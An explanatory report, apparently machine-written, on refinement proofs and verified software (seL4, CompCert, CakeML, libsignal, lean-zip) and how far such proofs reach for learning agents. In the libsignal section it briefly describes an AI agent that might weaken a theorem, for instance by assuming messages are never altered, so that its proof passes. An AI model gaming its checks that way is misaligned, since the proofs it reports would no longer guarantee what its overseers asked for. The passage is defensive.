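# From a proven abstract agent to verified running code: refinement proofs and where they break for learning systems

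## What refinement is and which links an agent's proof chain needs

Refinement is a relation between an abstract and a concrete description of a computing system. It holds when the abstract description allows every behaviour of the concrete system. Programmers use it to prove code correct in stages. They write a short specification, prove that a more detailed design refines it, and prove that the code refines the design. These proofs combine into one theorem that the code refines the specification. The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known program with such a proof.

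This method is awkward to apply to artificial agents. Most theorems about them concern mathematical objects, such as an agent that always takes the action of highest expected value, or a learning rule that converges after infinitely many trials. The program that actually runs is a binary that does rounded arithmetic on numbers that often came from training. A theorem about the mathematical agent supports conclusions about the binary only if a chain of refinement proofs connects the two.

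### Specifications and behaviours

A behaviour is a record of the inputs and outputs that an outside observer could see during one run, in the order they occur. A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours a system may show. Useful specifications nearly always leave some choices open.

Take an agent that must pick one of *n* actions, numbered from 0. Action *i* has a true value q(i). The specification allows any action whose value is within 0.1 of the best. The code looks through an array v of stored values and returns the first maximum:

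```
best := 0
i := 1
while i < n:
    if v[i] > v[best]: best := i
    i := i + 1
return best
```

Suppose three actions have values 0.93, 1.00 and 0.70, and the specification allows actions 0 and 1. If the array holds the exact values, the code always returns action 1, which is allowed, so it refines the specification. A program that always returned action 0 would also refine it, but one that returned action 2 even once would not.

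*Concerned with the Unprivileged* (Daum, Billing and Klein) defines refinement for state machines. A concrete machine refines an abstract one if, for every starting state and every finite sequence of inputs, the final states it can reach are a subset of those the abstract machine can reach. By itself, this definition accepts a useless program that loops forever, because the program reaches no final states and the empty set is a subset of every set. Proofs must therefore also show in some other way that the program finishes.

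### The refinement calculus

One way to require this is to use weakest preconditions, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s. Let P be a program and Q a postcondition, a condition on the final state. *Refinement*, by Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, describes wp(P, Q) as the condition that picks out all starting states from which P terminates in a state where Q holds. For the assignment x := x + 1 and the postcondition x > 5, the weakest precondition is x > 4. If a program may do either of two things and the choice is left open, both must lead to Q, so the program's weakest precondition is the conjunction of their weakest preconditions. This is called demonic choice, and the proof has to assume that it goes the worst way.

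With S for the specification and T for the program, refinement then reads:

S ⊑ T if and only if wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every postcondition Q.

T guarantees everything that S guarantees. A program T that never terminates fails this condition, because wp(T, true) is false everywhere.

The action example shows how the implication works. For the three values above, let Q be "the chosen action is worth at least 0.9". Both allowed actions satisfy Q, so wp(S, Q) and wp(T, Q) are both true. Now let Q be "the chosen action is action 1". The specification also allows action 0, so wp(S, Q) is false, but the code returns action 1, so wp(T, Q) is true. The implication still holds because a false statement implies any statement. In general, wp(S, Q) means that Q holds for every allowed action, and wp(T, Q) means that Q holds for the first maximum, which the code returns. When the stored values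 are exact, the first maximum is an allowed action, so the implication holds for every Q. The reverse implication fails for the second Q above, so the specification does not refine the code.

Refinement can also widen the range of inputs on which a program works. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) compares two small programs that divide a number x. The first may halve x if x is even, may divide it by 3 if x is a multiple of 3, and guarantees nothing otherwise. The second halves x if x is even and otherwise does an integer division by 3. The second program refines the first in two ways. For x = 6, it always gives 3, while the first may give 3 or 2. For x = 7, it still terminates, while the first may do anything.

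Ralph-Johan Back built the refinement calculus on Dijkstra's work in his doctoral thesis of 1978. It drew little interest at first, as Back and von Wright recall in *Refinement Calculus* (1997). That changed around 1987, when Joseph Morris published *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus* (1987) and Carroll Morgan began his own series of papers. Morgan's specification statement lets a programmer write a requirement at the very spot where code will later go. In his notation the action example is

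a : [n > 0, q(a) ≥ max q − 0.1]

which reads: assuming there is at least one action, change only the variable a, and leave it holding an action within 0.1 of the best. For an empty list of actions the statement guarantees nothing.

The notation also allows well-formed statements that no executable program can refine. For example, if the last part were q(a) ≥ max q + 0.1, the statement would require an action better than the best one. Morgan calls such statements miracles. A bad design step can lead a chain of refinements to one.

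These versions of the calculus treat programs that stop, but an agent that keeps acting has no final state worth describing. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa and Tripakis, 2014) extthe calculus to such systems by replacing sets of states with sets of possibly infinite input and output sequences.

### Forward simulation

A large program has far too many behaviours for anyone to compare them one at a time. Forward simulation replaces that comparison with a check on single steps. Whoever does the proof picks a state relation, which says which abstract states a concrete state may stand for, and then shows, in the version that Daum and colleagues use:

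1. every concrete starting state has a related abstract starting state;
2. if two states are related and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step on the same input that leads to a related state;
3. related states look the same to an outside observer at the end.

Item 2 usually takes most of the work. For the action chooser, the observer sees only the number of the chosen action. The abstract machine holds the true values q, and the concrete machine holds the array v, which need not match q exactly. The state relation can therefore require that each v[i] is within 0.05 of q(i), and that `best` is the first maximum among the entries the loop has examined so far.

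At the start the loop has examined only entry 0, and `best` is 0, which fits. Each pass through the loop looks at one more entry and keeps `best` correct. The abstract machine does nothing meanwhile, since Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, allow an invisible concrete step to correspond to no abstract step at all. When the loop ends and the code returns some action a, the abstract machine has to be able to choose a as well. Let b be the truly best action. Then

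q(a) ≥ v[a] − 0.05 ≥ v[b] − 0.05 ≥ q(b) − 0.1.

The outer inequalities use the bound on the stored values. The middle one holds because a is a maximum of the array. So a is within 0.1 of the best, and the specification allows it.

The code may now return an action that isn't the best. If the array stores the three values as 0.97, 0.96 and 0.72, the code returns action 0, which is really worth 0.93. The specification allows this, but its tolerance has to be 0.10, twice the storage error, because the chosen action can look 0.05 better than it is while the best one looks 0.05 worse. A storage error of 0.06 would be too large for that tolerance. Two actions worth 0.88 and 1.00 could both be stored as 0.94, and the code would return the one worth 0.88, which is 0.12 below the best.

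The argument so far does not show that the loop ends. An endless run of invisible steps would satisfy the step condition, since the abstract machine may stay in the same state during each one. To prove that the loop ends, we also need a quantity that shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero. Here n − i works, and Morgan and colleagues use the same quantity in their array search example.

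Forward simulation is sound but not complete. A correct simulation always establishes that the concrete behaviours are among the allowed ones, but some correct implementations have no forward simulation. Suppose the specification chooses an action before a "ready" signal, while the code reads a sensor after the signal before choosing. Both can produce exactly the same observable runs, but forward simulation fails because, right after the signal, it must relate the code's state to an abstract state in which the action is already fixed, and the code has not chosen yet. Backward simulation, which matches steps from the end of a run towards its start, handles such cases. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that the two techniques together suffice for all finite runs, and for infinite ones under a mild finiteness condition on the specification.

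### Why the steps compose

If every behaviour of C is a behaviour of B, and every behaviour of B is a behaviour of A, then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of A. Simulations compose in the same way, because composing the state relation between C and B with the one between B and A gives a simulation from C to A. A team can therefore prove that each level refines the one above it, and it follows that the lowest level refines the highest. Morgan and colleagues show for Dijkstra's language that replacing a fragment of a program with a refinement of it refines the whole program, so nobody has to redo the surrounding proof.

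Composition restricts the choice of middle levels. The middle level "return an exact maximum" works between the specification and the code if the stored values are exact. If they are off by 0.04, the code sometimes returns an action that is not a maximum, so it refines the specification but not the middle level. A level that allows no error breaks the chain at the next source of error below it. Designers therefore have to decide at the top how much error the lower levels may introduce, and include that allowance in the levels below.

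### What refinement preserves and what it can lose

Every run of the refined program is an allowed run, so if no allowed run does a certain bad thing, no run of the program does it either. For example, "the agent never picks an action more than 0.1 below the best" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment in a single run and nothing later undoes it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) state more generally in *Hyperproperties* that refinement never invalidates a property of individual runs.

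Some requirements concern the whole set of runs. Suppose anyone who sees the agent's action must learn nothing about a secret bit in the user's data. The specification allows either action, 0 or 1, whatever the bit is, so it meets the requirement. Code that always returns the secret bit as its action is a correct refinement, because the specification allows each of its runs, but it reveals the secret. Clarkson and Schneider use nearly the same example, in which a system may output 0, 1 or the secret bit, and a refinement always outputs the bit.

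Refinement can also break a requirement on an average. In the example, the mean value over the two allowed choices is 0.965. A refinement that always returns action 0 lowers it to 0.93, although every run still follows the rules. Refinement is guaranteed to preserve a requirement if removing runs from a system that meets it always leaves a system that meets it. Some confidentiality requirements satisfy this condition, including observational determinism, which requires that two runs that look alike to an ordinary user at the start continue to look alike.

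Compiler optimisations are meant to preserve what a program computes, but *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) starts from the known fact that standard ones can weaken or break a program's security properties. A familiar case is the line that overwrites a password with zeros after use, which an optimiser deletes because nothing reads the zeros. Mantel (2001) proposed special refinement operators that preserve information-flow properties, and Namjoshi and Tabajara have the compiler supply a checkable witness for each transformation. Both approaches need the security requirement in the proof from the beginning. Demonic choice also has no probabilities, so code that must draw random samples with the right frequencies needs a probabilistic form of refinement.

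### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Refinement proofs are long, and people make mistakes in long proofs. They therefore write refinement proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every inference. A small part of the program, the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), does this checking, and the rest consists of conveniences such as search procedures, libraries and an editor. The kernel rejects a faulty inference whether it came from a buggy search procedure, a careless person or an AI system. All three proof assistants let a user leave a gap to fill later, but they track these gaps, and a reader can check which axioms and gaps a theorem depends on.

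The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to establish what it claims, but that nobody has proved. It includes the proof checker's kernel, the logic, any added axioms, the computer that did the checking, the formal description of the programming language, and any unverified tool between the verified source code and the binary. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, connects the seL4 specification to its C code and takes the behaviour of the functions written in assembly language as axioms.

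The top specification is also part of the trusted base, and errors in it are easy to miss. Suppose someone writes q(a) ≤ max q + 0.1 instead of q(a) ≥ max q − 0.1. Every action satisfies the mistaken version, so a proof that the code meets it will be valid, and the proof assistant will accept it. Mistakes in the middle levels of a chain are much less serious, because the final theorem mentions only the two ends. They can make a proof impossible to complete, but they cannot make the theorem false.

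### Rounding

The proof about the action chooser treated values as real numbers. Computers mostly use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits. It holds every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can hold is 2^24 + 2. The sum 2^24 + 1 falls exactly halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2^24. So

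(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1.

Over the real numbers, both are 1. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on how the program groups the terms. This matters most on parallel hardware, where thousands of units each add up part of a sum and the grouping can change with the chip, the library or the size of the job. One formula over the reals then corresponds to many floating-point programs that give different results.

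In the example, suppose action 0 has a true value of 1, which the program computes as (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, and action 1 has a value of 0.5. The array then holds 0 and 0.5, so the code returns action 1, whose value is 0.5 below the best. If the program instead computes 2^24 + (1 − 2^24), the code returns action 0. The loop is the same in both cases, but the first grouping breaks the state relation because the stored 0 is not within 0.05 of the true value of 1.

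Most sums have smaller rounding errors. A single operation in this format has a relative error of at most 2^−24, about 6 parts in 100 million, as long as the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format. If the program adds 1,000 terms whose absolute values sum to at most 10, the total error stays around 0.0006 or less in any order, which is well within the specification's slack. A rounding proof mainly has to show that the calculation's error stays within that slack. It also has to rule out the special value "not a number", which floating point returns for operations such as 0/0. Every greater-than comparison with that value is false, so if v[0] held it, the loop would return action 0 whatever the other entries were.

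### The links for an agent

A complete proof chain for an agent that plans by explicit rules starts from an ideal agent defined purely in mathematics, whether or not a computer could run it. The chain then needs the following links.

| Link | What a proof has to show |
|---|---|
| Ideal agent to computable algorithm | The algorithm halts, and its choices stay within a stated distance of the ideal agent's |
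| Algorithm to program over real numbers | The loops and data structures carry out the algorithm, given exact arithmetic |
| Program over real numbers to floating-point program | Rounding errors stay below a stated bound, and no special value reaches a decision |
| Floating-point program to binary | The compiler preserves what the program computes, including the order and precision of its arithmetic |
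| Binary to hardware | The processor carries out each instruction as its formal model describes |

The combined error from all of them must stay within the allowance of 0.05. Suppose the true value of an action is an infinite sum of future rewards, each between 0 and 1, where each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A program can add only finitely many terms, and stopping after 53 leaves out at most 10 × 0.9^53, or about 0.038. That leaves 0.012 for rounding and every other error further down. If the program stopped after 50 terms, the omitted part alone could exceed 0.05, and the proof would fail even if the arithmetic were exact.

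A learned agent needs more links because a training program produces its array of values or, in a neural network, its much larger array of weights. A proof can show that the training program computes the updates in its specification. A separate proof has to cover the weights from a particular run, since correct training code can produce bad weights from sparse or misleading data. The program that loads and runs the weights needs the same links as any other program, from real arithmetic down to hardware.

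The action chooser's refinement proof holds unchanged if v comes from training, provided every stored value is within 0.05 of the true one. The difficulty is in proving that bound, which a correct training program does not guarantee. Somebody would have to prove it for the actual array, against a formal definition of q, and for many of the tasks people give to learned systems, nobody has written such a definition.

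## The seL4 kernel and the verified compilers CompCert and CakeML

An operating-system kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that handles threads, address spaces, messages between programs, interrupts and access rights, and leaves device drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. A program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it, which is a reference to a kernel object together with a set of rights. In 2009 the seL4 team finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how they did it.

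### The layers

The abstract specification uses sets, lists and trees to describe the effect of every system call. It does not specify which thread runs next, so the kernel may run any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does nothing.

The executable specification fills in the data structures and algorithms. It began as a prototype, written in the functional language Haskell, that the designers could run on a hardware simulator with real user programs. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL. A mistake in that tool could not make the final theorem false, because the executable specification is only a middle level.

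The team wrote the C code by hand from the prototype because Haskell's runtime system is much larger than the kernel and depends on garbage collection. Another tool translates the C code into Isabelle, and a mistake in this translation would matter because the proof is about the tool's output. Klein and colleagues therefore defined their subset of C in great detail, starting with a model of memory as a function from addresses to bytes. The subset excludes `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable.

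| Layer | Size | Proof that it refines the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | (top layer) |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 of Haskell | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines, or 15,000 once in Isabelle | 55,000 lines, under 3 person-years |
| Binary | Output of the GCC compiler | None in 2009; later an automatic check of the compiled code |

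### One system call through the proof

seL4's simplest system call is yield, which a thread uses to give up the rest of its turn. Suppose thread A calls it. Threads A and B have priority 100, and thread C has priority 50. Thread D has priority 200 but is waiting for a message. It is still in the queue for its priority because the kernel removes blocked threads only when it comes across them.

At the abstract level the runnable threads are A, B and C, so the kernel may switch to any of them or to the idle thread. The executable specification moves A to the back of its queue and then searches the queues from the highest priority down. It finds D, which cannot run, and removes it from the queue. Then it finds B and switches to it. In the C code each queue is a linked list in memory, so moving A means changing a few pointers.

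In the lower simulation proof, the state relation requires the pointers in memory to represent the same queues as the executable specification. Both have the queue A, B at priority 100 before the call and B, A after it. The proof must also show that every pointer the code follows is aligned and not null.

In the upper proof, the abstract state has no queues, so removing D and moving A change nothing in it. The switch to B needs a matching abstract step. The search has just checked that B can run, and the state relation requires both levels to agree on which threads can run, so the abstract machine can also pick B. Together, the two simulations show that the C code's switch to B is allowed.

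The abstract specification would allow a kernel that ran the idle thread every time. The priority rule first appears in the executable specification, so a user who cares about priorities needs the theorem that the C code refines that specification.

Between system calls, the model lets a user program change any memory it can access, in any way. Every layer uses this same model, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too. Klein and colleagues also proved that every system call terminates.

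Most calls are harder to verify than yield. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that nothing still refers to an object inside it. The code does this with one pointer comparison, which checks only that the capability for the block has no descendants in a tree of capabilities. To justify this shortcut, the team proved that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and that any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. So if the block's capability has no descendants, no object in the block is in use. The kernel has over 150 such invariants, conditions that every operation must preserve, and they took about 80% of the effort in the upper proof.

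### The cost of the proof

The proof took about 20 person-years, about 9 on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later put the total at around 25. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof and its libraries came to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need about 6 person-years of proof.

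Some later changes took little work, such as a new system call that combined several existing ones and took a day to build and less than a week to prove. Changes that disturbed invariants throughout the kernel took much longer. A new kind of single-use capability changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the present kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and its proofs at well over a million. He also reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

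Verifying seL4's C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before verification began in earnest. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with null.

### What the proof assumed

In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware were correct. By 2014, when Klein, Andronick and colleagues published *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the team no longer had to assume that the compiler and linker were correct, but the other assumptions remained.

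According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. But the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical fault that also affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm processors, a thread with enough capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The fault had been in every earlier version. The same release fixed an error in how the kernel saves and restores one register when it switches between threads.

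Neither fault contradicts the theorem, because both were in operations that the proof assumes to be correct. But the theorem rules out crashes only if those assumptions hold, and one of them did not. The next release, 17.0.0, came with an audit of code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations, and the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues.

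### Checking each compilation

The seL4 team checks GCC's output rather than trying to verify the compiler itself, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. This method, known as translation validation, starts with a formal model of Arm instructions in HOL4, another proof assistant. A tool uses the model to derive what each function in the binary does to registers and memory, and puts the result in the same form as the function's meaning in C. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the two agree along every path through the function. If the function contains loops, the tool must also find matching points in the two versions and use induction.

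If GCC miscompiles a function, the check fails. It can also fail on correct output when the solvers find no proof, and the developers then have to change the code or the compiler settings. Each new binary needs a new check.

Translation validation removes the need for a proof about GCC. It also guards against ambiguities in the C standard, which GCC may read differently from the seL4 team. Because it compares the binary with the same definition of C that the kernel proof uses, it would catch a difference that mattered. However, it adds the solvers to the trusted base, and Klein and colleagues note in their 2014 overview that the result is, strictly speaking, not a single theorem in Isabelle.

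### Proving the compiler once

A verified compiler comes with a proof about every program it will ever compile. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began in the mid-2000s, is the best-known example. Its proof is in Rocq, and its main theorem is roughly this:

If CompCert turns a C program S into an assembly program T without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S.

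A program's behaviour here also includes whether it stops. Reading past the end of an array, for example, is undefined behaviour, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a program that does this. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only use and testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

CompCert works in many small passes, each with its own proof, and the proofs compose like the refinement steps in seL4. For most passes, the developers prove that the compiled program can match each step of the source program, which is the opposite direction from the simulations above. This direction is easier to prove because one source step often becomes several instructions, and it is enough because the compiled program is deterministic, so it can't behave any other way. To assign variables to registers, CompCert runs an unproved search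 and checks the result with a proved checker, which is translation validation inside a verified compiler.

Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, gave CompCert an unusually hard test. It generates random C programs without undefined behaviour, compiles each with several compilers and compares what the compiled programs print. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The bugs Csmith found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which at that time translated source text into CompCert's first formal language without verification. Another came from the model of PowerPC assembly, which did not limit the size of a constant that the real instruction stores in a 16-bit field. The proof therefore held for the model even though CompCert could produce constants too large for the real instruction.

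Random testing with Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle of CompCert. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports, in a passage that the seL4 Foundation quotes, that every other compiler tested had bugs in that part. As of early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors anywhere in CompCert's then-current development version. Random tests cannot show that no bugs are left, but these results are what one would expect if the proof kept wrong-code errors out of the verified part.

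CakeML is a functional language, close to Standard ML, with a compiler verified in HOL4. Its correctness theorem goes down to machine code, while CompCert's main theorem stops at assembly, so CompCert's users must trust the assembler and linker. The compiled CakeML program behaves as the source program does, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. Stopping early can't break a rule such as "never send this command", but it can break one such as "always send a reply".

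CakeML's developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant, which produced a compiler binary that the theorem covers. CompCert's developers generate OCaml code from their Rocq definitions by extraction, so a user has to trust the extraction and the OCaml compiler. CakeML is also the last step in a pipeline for physical controllers, described later in this report.

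The seL4 proof can't be combined directly with CompCert's correctness theorem, even though it rules out undefined behaviour in the kernel, because the two use different models of C's memory. CompCert's model puts each object in a separate block. The seL4 proof treats memory as one array of bytes, and the kernel turns free memory into thread records and page tables as it runs. Somebody would first have to prove that the kernel's code behaves the same under both models.

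### Keeping secrets through refinement

Refinement can break confidentiality, as in the earlier example of code that returns a secret bit because the specification allows either bit. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues avoid this by proving a property that refinement preserves. They divide programs into partitions and say which partitions may pass information to which others. A simplified version of the property is that if two states look the same to a partition, then every state the kernel can reach from the first looks the same to that partition as every state it can reach from the second by the same steps.

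Removing reachable states cannot make this property false, so refinement preserves it. The specification must satisfy the property first, which limits the choices it can leave open. A specification that allows either bit fails, since the kernel could return 0 from one state and 1 from the other. The scheduler that may pick any thread has the same problem, because its choice could depend on another partition's secrets. Murray and colleagues gave seL4 a scheduler that switches between partitions in a fixed order with fixed time slices, and that chooses a thread within a partition using only that partition's own state. They then proved the property for the abstract specification and carried it down to the C code by refinement. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of a direct proof.

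The theorem holds only for systems in which devices cannot write directly to memory, drivers poll for interrupts, and partitions cannot exchange synchronous messages. The proof also does not cover timing. A partition can make a system call just before its time slice ends and so delay the next partition by an amount that carries information.

### What is verified today

Each proof applies to a particular processor architecture and set of kernel options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its more recent news announcements.

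| Configuration | Proved properties | Floating-point support |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, system initialisation | No |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX8MM board | Functional correctness | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Functional correctness | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Yes |
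| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with strict limits on processor time | Functional correctness | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness, without the fast path for messages | Yes |

Heiser (2021) also announced a binary proof for RISC-V in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, but the configurations page lists one only for the Sabre Lite. None of these configurations covers more than one processor core. The configuration with the most complete proofs has no floating-point support, which nearly all neural-network code would use.

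### What an AI agent would share with seL4

The seL4 team could write down what a correct kernel does. Their abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. Some parts of an agent can be specified this way too, such as the earlier action chooser or a filter that must block certain commands, but "give the user good advice" cannot.

The team could also change the kernel to suit the proof. They replaced most interrupts with polling at a few fixed points, moved memory allocation to user programs, and made about 200 changes to the executable specification during the upper proof alone. Engineers could change an agent's planning loop or permission checks in the same way, but not its trained weights. If one weight makes a proof difficult, they cannot replace it with something simpler as they could a line of code, and retraining changes all the other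 weights as well.

Kernel data is discrete, so the state relation can require a queue in memory to match the queue in the specification exactly. An agent that computes with rounded values needs a relation with an error bound, like the one for the action chooser.

Proofs about agents differ even more from seL4's in what they must assume about the surroundings. seL4's theorem holds whatever user programs do, because it covers only the kernel's own behaviour. A guarantee that an agent will earn a high reward, or that a robot will not hit anyone, also depends on what the world does. If the world may do anything, no choice of action can ensure either result, so the proof needs assumptions about the world, which become part of the trusted base.

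The same unrestricted model of user programs makes seL4 useful underneath an agent that nobody can verify. A neural network in a partition is a user program, so the isolation theorem applies to it whatever it has learned. If the system is suitably configured and the hardware works correctly, the network cannot overwrite another partition's memory without the right capability. The theorem does not restrict what the network does with the capabilities it has.

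## libsignal and lean-zip: proofs written by AI agents for working code

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, more than most software owners could pay for. AI agents now write proofs of comparable difficulty in weeks. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal. This library is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, over 30 times the length of seL4's.

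### What the agents proved about Signal

Two people who start a conversation on Signal first agree on a shared secret through a handshake called PQXDH. It works even if the recipient is offline, because the recipient's phone has already left some public keys on a server. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then changes the keys throughout the conversation. It provides forward secrecy, which means that a thief who copies today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, because each new key is derived with a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. It also provides post-compromise security, because the two phones keep mixing in fresh secrets that soon lock the thief out of new messages, but only after the thief loses access to the phone.

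Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents proved both properties, along with authentication and the secrecy of the handshake. They used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect: an attacker can read, block and forge network traffic, but can open a ciphertext only with the right key. A computational proof treats keys and messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient program that may guess. Its theorem usually has the form

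chance of breaking the protocol ≤ total chance of breaking its cryptographic building blocks + a very small number.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with a future quantum computer, the agents proved only that the handshake stays secret, and only symbolically. That guarantee is weaker because a symbolic proof cannot rule out an attack that exploits the mathematics of the encryption.

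Most earlier proofs about cryptographic protocols cover only the design. The libsignal proofs extend to a binary for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler that produced it. But the theorem covers only that binary, so a new version of libsignal, or the same version compiled with other settings, needs its own proof, just as each new seL4 binary needs its own check.

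### Who wrote what

The people on the project chose the scope and wrote instructions for several kinds of agent. Agents then drafted a formal model of the machine, including AArch64 instructions, registers, memory and the behaviour of a Linux process. People and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.

Other agents wrote the proofs without supervision. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that they wrote about 1.2 million lines on the protocol and 5.3 million on the machine code. Agents then audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck.

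A proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish the task might change the theorem to one that is easier to prove. For example, it could add the assumption that the attacker never alters a message, and the kernel would accept a proof of that weaker theorem.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. That is more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, although the count includes the machine model. A mistake in these lines could do the same damage as the one in CompCert's model of PowerPC assembly.

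### What the theorem leaves out

The binary is a small command-line harness linked with libsignal. It sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The theorem does not cover group chats, the Signal app or the rest of the phone.

It also leaves out key generation, and if an attacker can predict the keys, the other protections fail. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), from another project on AI-written proofs, cites a 2008 case in which Debian had to replace OpenSSL packages because their random number generator was predictable.

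The low-level cryptographic routines appear in the proof only as contracts, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out. A contract for an encryption routine might state that, given a key and a message, the routine returns the correct ciphertext and changes no other memory. The proof uses this contract wherever the program calls the routine, and does not cover the routine's own instructions. If the routine has a bug that breaks its contract, the security theorem no longer applies to the real program.

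Even if a routine is correct, its security depends on another assumption, that the encryption is hard to break. More proof work could replace the contracts with theorems about code, but it could not remove this assumption, because nobody knows how to prove that the ciphers and key exchanges in practical use resist every efficient attack.

### Two old bugs

The AlphaProof Code team put two real, long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the program to check whether their specification was too weak to exclude insecure programs. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy copy violated a symbolic security theorem.

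A proof of the violation is much better evidence that a program is insecure than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which may mean only that the agent did not find the proof. But the team knew about both bugs in advance, so the test shows that the specification excludes those two and provides little evidence about faults that nobody thought to specify. The analysis of the current code found no new vulnerabilities.

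### Proving Rust source code: SymCrypt

SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, contains the kind of routine whose contract the Signal proof assumes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs about SymCrypt's Rust source code. The tool Charon extracts the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates it into Lean functions.

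The translation takes advantage of Rust's ownership rules. While one part of a safe Rust program holds a reference through which it can change a value, no other part can read or change that value. Take this function, which adds one to a number in memory:

```
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

Aeneas can translate a Rust function that adds one to a 32-bit number in memory into a Lean function that takes a number and returns either the next number or an error. It returns the error when the input is the largest 32-bit number. The Lean function does not model memory. In C, a proof would also have to show that no other pointer points to the same memory location, and much of the seL4 proof deals with questions of this kind.

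The SymCrypt team began without AI and later handed the proofs to agents, along with supporting material such as lemmas and loop invariants. The agents add nothing to the trusted base, because Lean checks what they write. The trusted base does include Charon, Aeneas and the Rust compiler, and an error in any of them might mean that the theorem doesn't hold for the binary. In return for trusting these tools, the team can prove properties of the code as its programmers wrote it and update the proofs when the code changes.

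### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

AI agents also wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and its proofs. Because its code is in Lean, no translation from another language is necessary. Its main theorem states that for every compression level and every input under a fixed size limit,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data.

Decompression therefore succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes. This is a strong guarantee for a compression library because it rules out silent data loss. The theorem would also hold, though, for a library that copied its input without compressing it. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't guarantee anything about how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file.

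Fuzzing tests that case by running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately altered inputs and watching for crashes and illegal memory accesses. About 105 million runs on lean-zip found no memory error in the verified code, but they did find two faults outside it.

One was a crash in the ZIP archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser could read an enormous size from a file's header and try to reserve that much memory.

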